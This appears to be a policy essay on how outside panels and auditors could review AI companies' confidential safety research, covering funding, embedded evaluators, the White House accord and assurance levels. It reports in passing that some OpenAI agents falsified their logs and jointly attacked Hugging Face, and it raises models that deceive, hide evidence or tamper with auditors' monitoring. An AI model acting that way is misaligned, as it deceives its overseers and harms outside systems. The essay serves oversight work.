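AI companies could pay into a pooled fund that hires the reviewers, so that no company could withhold a fee because it disliked a report. The companies could still weaken the reviews together by keeping the fund small, so someone else should set the contributions and the fees. Gujarat's flat fee, fixed in advance, also kept auditors from competing on price.

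Random assignment would prevent a company from choosing a lenient reviewer, but it requires several reviewers who are competent in the subject and can keep secrets. Software specialists, for example, could not usefully judge research on biological weapons, so the organisers could draw only from qualified reviewers. They could also let a company object to a reviewer for a good reason, such as the reviewer having worked for a rival. A company should not be able to object without a reason, because it could then remove the strictest reviewers. In the earlier example, removing the two strictest of the five evaluators would lower the average estimate from 3% to 2%.

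A government could pay reviewers from public money, as DOE does for its advisory committee. The reviewers would then not depend on the companies for money, but they would be exposed to politics. The government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and it can abolish a panel, as the Trump administration did with many science advisory committees. Reviews would also be expensive for the government if each one needed as much computing power as the Hugging Face investigation.

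Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, and it decides who may carry out these audits and investigates and fines auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

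An overseer of AI auditors could check only their paperwork unless it saw much of the same secret material they do. AI companies may resist showing it to another organisation. Several of the proposal's writers work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in how much auditing there is and who may do it. But they would be among the first to be overseen, which makes their support for an overseer more credible.

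### METR's free credits and its need for access

METR does not accept payment from companies for independent assessments, but it accepts free computing credits. Its early evaluations for Anthropic and OpenAI relied on credits and non-public access from the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

The credits seem too small to make METR financially dependent. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The credits it used at OpenAI were worth less than 1% of that, and it could not have spent them on salaries. The credits matter more because they determine how much a reviewer can examine. The Hugging Face investigators could search all their transcripts only because OpenAI gave them so much computing power. A company that wanted a shallower review could offer less and still truthfully say that it had opened its records.

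Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than credits, because donors can pay METR's staff but cannot buy it that access. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure to preserve such relationships, because evaluators who hope to be given access again have a reason to be lenient.

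Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial criteria. Operational independence is harder, because any organisation that specialises in the most advanced models needs the cooperation of the few companies that make them. METR has still published unwelcome conclusions, such as its finding in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

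A guaranteed term of access would reduce the pressure. If a company agreed to admit an evaluator for three years regardless of what the evaluator reported, the evaluator could write a critical report in the first year without losing access for the next two. The evaluator would still have to think about renewal in the third year, so an outside body should choose the next evaluator.

Refusing a company's fee can also shift the conflict of interest to the evaluator's donors. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with such a stake could lose money because of a critical report. Evaluators could partly address this by asking large donors to declare their holdings and publishing the answers.

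The consulting firm Accenture has a closer financial tie to Anthropic, which it will evaluate. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its managers would still have good commercial reasons to avoid offending Anthropic.

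### What the companies promised

Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a company with continuing access. Apollo Research argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In the past, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders can't assess those by testing only the model.

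Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI said it would match the offer. Anthropic has since divided its evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA.

| Tier at Anthropic | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
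| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

Only METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, a subject METR's two reviews of that report did not cover. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means SecureBio has something to gain from pleasing Anthropic while writing its review.

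UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank inspectors have.

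OpenAI's first four assessors have narrower access. In an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. UA.News reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unflattering.

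OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is plausible for a first attempt, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company was ready to give it. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, a weaker commitment, without mentioning Altman's promise.

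Anthropic has also invited an outside group, METR, to review several of the risk reports it publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that it writes for itself. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark every place where private evidence influenced their conclusions. Readers could then at least see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

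### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

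- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the power to check these controls and fix problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls work as intended
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

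The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on what the auditor will see. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the findings. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could make audits easier to compare, but they would be writing the rules for their own auditors.

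A board committee could be useful because its members can demand documents from managers and could read an auditor's unredacted report. But they have a duty to the company, so they may be reluctant to tell the public about a problem that would hurt it.

The signatories accept in the accord that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Until that happens, a company that dropped its auditor would break a public promise and face embarrassment, but the accord would impose no penalty.

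### What follows from refusal

Gujarat's audit system is a useful comparison because a factory cannot decline to take part. The table includes the system's ordinary rules, under which the factory still chose its auditor.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewers | What they see | Who gets the findings | What follows if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, spring 2026 | Anthropic | The reports, internal reviews and answers to questions | The public, unless Anthropic uses its veto | METR could say that a review was under way |
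| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Anthropic | Internal systems, except for some protected information | The public, after limited redactions | METR can publicly dispute a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Records that bear on four agreed claims | The public, after redactions | Apollo can name questions it could not assess |
| White House accord | Each company | Not specified in the four commitments | A committee of the company's board | The company breaks a voluntary promise |
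| Gujarat's ordinary audits | The factory, from certified auditors | Pollution and the measures to control it | The factory and the regulator | The state can close the factory and cut off its water and electricity |

Gujarat could require factories to submit audit reports, but it could not ensure the reports were accurate while the factories chose and paid the auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR has roughly the opposite weakness, because METR can probably report honestly on what it sees, but nobody could compel Anthropic to keep giving it access. A reliable system would need both a duty to admit reviewers and a way to choose them that the company does not control.

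Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to press companies to undergo audits without legally requiring all of them to do so. Governments could require an audit before they buy an AI system, with stricter requirements for defence and health. Insurers might also want audits before they cover a company against harm from its models. This pressure works only on companies that want the contract or the insurance, and a buyer may care more about the product than about research that the company never used in it.

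Courts and regulators can sometimes force a company to hand over documents. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI industry, Tom's Guide reports, and California is suing OpenAI. Lawyers in these cases may uncover an unpublished study that a friendly reviewer would not have seen. But they will be looking for evidence of broken laws, and have little reason to ask whether a company's research has neglected an important danger.

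### Do these arrangements cover safety research?

Auditors under the accord must assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. They may read some safety research to do this, but the accord does not require them to judge it. A monitor can work as intended and still target the wrong behaviour, perhaps because the study behind its design was flawed.

The embedded evaluators come closer. According to ITPro, Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training, looking for gaps and possible improvements. This is a review of research methods, but it covers only one group of tests. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, so it may also find that some of the research behind them was unsound.

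Apollo could find a flawed or unpublished study if it bears on one of the four claims. Suppose worrying early results had led OpenAI to drop a project on whether models can hide their reasoning. Apollo would have good reason to ask about it. But none of the four assessors would need to examine a dropped project on whether people become addicted to OpenAI's chatbots, although Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should cover.

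METR's staff at Anthropic are probably best placed to look at safety research as a whole, because they can use many internal systems and talk to employees freely. But their agreement covers Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, so they could read a lot of the company's research without having to find out how many projects it had started, which ones it had abandoned, or why.

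## Could a panel review a whole portfolio of proprietary AI safety research?

To judge a company's safety research as a whole, a panel would need an inventory of every project, including failed ones, and permission to examine any project on it.

### What the portfolio contains, and how much of it is secret

Published papers are only one part of a company's safety research. The portfolio also includes experiments that nobody wrote up, methods that failed, abandoned projects, and tests that managers used to decide whether to release a model.

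A company's unpublished work can matter more than its papers. If a method for detecting deception failed in an internal trial, outsiders would want to know whether the company still relies on a similar one. They also cannot tell from the public record whether a project ended because the idea was poor, its leader left, or early results were unwelcome.

Outsiders have no reliable figure for how much safety research companies withhold, and most of the recent evidence concerns other kinds of research. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and said the company wanted to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

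Later that year Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, now works at METR. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) notes that Wired relied on four sources and that OpenAI said it had only widened the scope of its economic research. This doesn't show that either company treats safety research the same way, but a company that holds back other awkward findings could easily hold back safety findings too.

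Fortune (2025) reported that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the public document that summarises a model's abilities and test results. Google DeepMind said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but a week later it still had not published the report, so customers could not read the safety results.

Counts of published papers are hard to interpret. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, counts company papers relevant to extreme risks from AI. Google DeepMind's total fell from 13 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 7 to 11 to 20. DeepMind may have done less of this research, published less of what it did, or moved to topics that the count leaves out. It published another seven papers in the first five months of 2026, so any decline may be over.

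Companies have several reasons to withhold information. If a company revealed how much computing power it spends on AI research, its rivals might race to match it, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Details of its security could help attackers, and the results of test attacks on its safeguards could damage its reputation. Avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, but a test result that embarrasses a company can also help attackers.

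Outside evaluators sometimes want the secrecy themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of them, including government testers in the United States and Britain, prefer not to make their full findings public.

Secrecy may also increase. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and 20% expected companies to release them. This is a small group, but if their predictions are right, outsiders will be unable to repeat safety experiments on some of the most important models.

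### What a panel could learn from the whole

When METR reviewed a risk report, it could test each step of the argument. A panel with a full inventory of projects could also compare them with one another and with the public record.

Suppose a company studied a monitor for dangerous behaviour eight times and published only the three studies in which it worked. Each paper might be accurate, and a risk report that cited them might be logical. A panel could spot the selective publication by listing all eight studies, much as researchers used the FDA's files to find unpublished antidepressant trials. It would still have to read the other five, because some may have tested an early version of the monitor or contained a bug.

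A panel could also look for problems that nobody is studying. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) tried this with published work, sorting 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches to safety. It found none specifically about the safety of many AI agents working together, although DeepMind had studied how agents interact in general. Two years later, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. A panel could have found out whether OpenAI had unpublished research on the subject.

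*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so commercial pressure probably doesn't fully explain the low share.

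Maps of published work can give a badly wrong picture of what companies are doing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025, almost all at conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these papers, 72% are about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are about biological risks, tests for dangerous abilities, ways to control untrustworthy models, or scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

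OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has teams or projects on dangerous abilities, control and scheming. Companies may publish such work on their own websites, or not at all. A panel that saw a company's inventory of research projects would not have to guess from publications what the company was working on.

An inventory would also reveal duplicated work, such as two teams running the same experiment because neither knew about the other. The duplication wastes effort, but matching results make the finding more credible. If the results disagree and the company published only one, the discrepancy would merit a deep read.

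Finally, a panel could compare a company's stated priorities with how it allocates its resources. Suppose a company calls the detection of sabotage its most urgent safety problem, but the inventory shows that the subject received 3% of safety researchers' time and 1% of their computing power. The company should have to explain the difference, and it may have a good explanation, since some important research needs little staff time or computing power.

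Outsiders cannot make this comparison today. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety research, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, which was more than ten. OpenAI listed eight subjects but gave no staff count.

### How AI companies differ from government funders

A committee of visitors can wait five years between reviews partly because grant programmes change slowly, but AI companies change much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

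Slow review is less of a problem for finished research, because a flaw such as using the wrong data will still be there months later. The panel's assessment of the portfolio's balance would go out of date sooner, since a company can create a team or reallocate computing power within weeks. The panel could carry out a full review once a year and examine changes to the inventory every few months.

Finding independent experts would be harder than it is for DOE, which can draw on scientists from many universities and laboratories. Tom's Guide cites an estimate from the documentary *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety. The estimate must use a narrow definition, given how many safety papers appear each year, but far fewer people have experience with the most advanced models.

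The same people therefore turn up repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index recorded that Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access. He later helped investigate OpenAI. This shows how small the field is, but it is not evidence of bias, and his experience may have made him a better investigator. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. Such a rule would protect secrets but leave fewer people to choose from.

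A panel could include people who aren't AI safety specialists. A statistician could check whether the data support a conclusion, and a software engineer could check whether the code matches the report's description of it. The Future of Life Institute found seven experts, most of them academics, to grade companies without conflicts of interest. But they read mainly public documents at home, and some might refuse to sign a strict NDA or spend a week in a company's offices.

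Protecting secrets is also a bigger problem for AI companies than for DOE, whose visitors mostly read about research that scientists intend to publish. A company's list of failed methods could save a rival months of work, and a list of failed safeguards could show an attacker where to begin. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Members of a clean team see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A reviewer might therefore have to avoid competing research for a while, which would suit a retired scientist better than an active one.

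Government panels could also question people about the work under review, but AI companies increasingly give research to AI agents. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic expects in its Responsible Scaling Policy that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that these systems may become able to deceive and to hide evidence.

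An agent can also run so many experiments that a "project" becomes hard to define. Suppose an agent tries 200 versions of a safeguard that does not work, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. On average, ten versions will appear to succeed. An inventory that listed only the best one would be misleading, so each entry should include the number of versions the agent tried.

There may be no employee who can explain why an AI agent dropped an experiment, but agents can leave complete logs, which human researchers seldom do. A panel could sample those logs directly, although it would have to consider that they might be false, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. The inventory should also state how much of each project AI carried out and which person checked it.

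### The frontier auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for confidential reviews of AI companies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the public how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
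| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, $1 million or more | Negligence, selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
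| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

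At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence, repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff from several departments. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-3 auditors could examine any system, process or decision, and someone other than the company would pay them. AAL-4 would add unannounced inspections and several independent teams. It could support an AI arms-control agreement between the United States and China, whose governments would not trust each other's claims. Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible when they wrote. Their projected dates assumed that large investments would begin soon, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

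METR's 11-week study of Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of private data and staff interviews. That supports the prediction that AAL-2 would become possible during 2026, at least for a company that cooperates.

The levels are not designed for portfolio review, but Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved AI system and overlook a more dangerous one. A panel reviewing research could make the same mistake by reading only a company's best studies.

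None of the four descriptions mentions an inventory of research projects. AAL-2 auditors might notice that a company had picked its best results to support a safety claim, but they would have little reason to look for a neglected subject. AAL-3 auditors would have the authority to examine an abandoned project if they knew it existed. An inventory would therefore be useful at either level, and at AAL-2 it would cost little compared with the rest of the audit.

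### What the AI Safety Index can and cannot show

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies from the outside. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. It also sent nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Its seven experts then graded the areas they knew best. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The French company Mistral came last with an F.

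The index can grade companies that do not cooperate, as it did when xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral ignored its survey, whereas a company can avoid a portfolio review by refusing it. Readers of the index can also look up most of the evidence and decide whether a grade is fair.

But the institute cannot verify what companies say, and it says it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, Z.ai reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, but the index counts no papers from Z.ai on extreme risks. The centre works on immediate product safety and may not study those risks, or it may have studied them without publishing anything. A panel could find out by reading the centre's project list.

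The grades also reflect contested opinions about what a responsible company should do. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, said the framework did not suit how it develops them, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

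A portfolio panel could use the index to prepare its questions. If a company says it has a team working on a particular danger but has published nothing about it, the panel should find that team's projects in the inventory. The index would still be useful for comparing companies, because different panels might apply different standards.

### A plan for 120 projects in five days

Suppose six reviewers visit a company for five eight-hour days. They have 240 hours for 120 projects.

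| Task | Hours | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|
| Screening summaries | 40 | Two people read each summary for 10 minutes |
| Deep reads | 130 | One person spends five hours on each of 26 projects |
| Interviews | 30 | Pairs of reviewers hold 15 one-hour interviews |
| Writing | 40 | Each reviewer has almost seven hours |

Screening takes up most of the first day, and writing takes up most of the last. The summaries must be short because, at the Australian grant reviewers' pace, ten minutes is enough for only about 330 words.

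Each summary should give the project's original question, its result, its dates, the staff time and computing power it used, whether the company published it, and why it ended. From these summaries alone, the reviewers could add up the resources used on each subject.

The plan leaves no time to test whether the inventory is complete, so someone independent of the managers under review should check this before the visit. The reviewers would also need to learn the company's software in advance.

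If six of the 120 projects had serious flaws and the summaries were good, as in the earlier invented example, the reviewers would flag about 16 projects. They would have room for ten more, which they should choose at random from the rest. On average, they would find 3.4 of the six flaws.

If screening was no better than chance, they would find 0.9 flaws on average and have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

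Five hours may be too little time to reach the 70% success rate the example assumes for a deep read, especially if a reviewer has to rerun someone else's code. At a 40% success rate, the panel would find only about two flaws, even with good summaries. It could spend longer on fewer projects, or have an AI model check the calculations while the reviewer reads the internal discussion.

At the end of the week, the panel could say whether the company's published claims matched its records for the projects the panel had read. It could name subjects that no project covered and describe where the money went. It could also report whether the company tended to abandon projects after unwelcome results, though it might find too few examples to be sure.

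The panel could not say that the rest of the portfolio was sound. Even if its readers never missed a flaw and found none in the ten randomly drawn projects, up to about a quarter of the unflagged projects could still be flawed, at 95% confidence. The panel also could not rule out that the company had kept a project off every record, or conclude that the company's models were safe.

The review would not exactly match any one assurance level. The panel would read internal records and interview staff, as at AAL-2, but would have less time than AAL-1 auditors usually get. It should claim no more than limited assurance, and say which projects it read and how it chose them.

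### Should a company invite a panel now?

Supporters of confidential review can point out that companies already use unpublished research to decide whether their models are safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot give the public justified confidence, because many important details are rightly confidential and only experts can interpret them. Even limited reviews have done some good. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Claude after a question from METR, and OpenAI changed an experiment on its open-weight models after outside experts criticised it.

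Delay also makes review harder because records disappear, as the radiation committee discovered. AI companies may lose theirs much sooner if staff leave and teams delete old data to save space.

One objection is that only a company that expected to pass would invite a panel. The panel could make the invitation riskier for the company by insisting on a random draw and on the right to report missing records. But companies could still refuse to sign, so readers could infer nothing about them from a good result at a company that did.

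Other people would rather have companies publish more than let a few outsiders read in private. Any scientist can check, repeat or build on a published study, and can spend more than five hours on it. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's new rules might have kept the company from readily sharing a project like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has helped scientists everywhere. Private review could even reduce openness if companies offered it as a substitute for publication.

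Strauss and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that companies have a financial interest in neglecting or playing down the harm their products do, and that academic partnerships often let the company approve what researchers publish. They want outside researchers to have structured access to data on how people use AI, with legal protection for companies that share it.

Companies should publish research by default when it is safe to share, but a panel would still be needed. Readers cannot tell from accurate papers what a company left out, and some studies should stay secret, such as those that explain how to defeat a safeguard against biological weapons. A panel could increase openness by telling the company which of the projects it read could safely be published, then telling the public how many of those the company released.

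A third group wants legal powers first. Some experts told Reuters that without legislation and agreed standards, companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. The companies and evaluators have even discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI strengthen the case for legal protection. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, a panel would learn little from 30 hours of interviews with staff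 who were afraid to speak, and a law would protect them better than a company's promise not to punish them.

But legislators do not yet know what to require. They would have to define a project, a complete inventory and a legitimate redaction, and a voluntary trial would show them which definitions work. A badly designed law can still produce false reports, as happened with Gujarat's compulsory audits. American legislation may also take a long time, since CNBC reports that President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing". But a trial should not be used to justify further delay, so the company and the panel should agree on an end date and publish what they learned about the method.

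The remaining critics think a short review could do more harm than good. A company could tell customers and investors that independent experts had reviewed all its safety research, and few people would ask how much the experts had read.

The research may also rest on weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A panel might confirm that a company carried out a hundred studies honestly even if none of them could predict what its next model would do.

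The panel can guard against this partly through its charge, which should cover whether the company's methods can support its claims as well as whether staff applied them correctly. A contract could also bar the company from mentioning the review in advertising without stating how many projects the panel read. Some people would still see only a headline, so a panel that cannot get these terms should decline the work.

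The same critics worry about leaks, with some reason. METR has had two security incidents, and Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two leading companies. An inventory would add to the danger by putting a company's failed safeguards and abandoned methods in one document, so a thief would not have to search for them.

The company could keep the inventory on an offline computer and show each reviewer only the part they need. It could leave out a few exceptionally dangerous projects, as long as the panel reported how many were left out and one trusted member checked the reasons. Six more readers may add less risk than the company fears. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy already lets a large number of its employees read its unredacted risk reports. But reviewers are more likely than current employees to work with a rival next,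 which is a good reason to require a waiting period.
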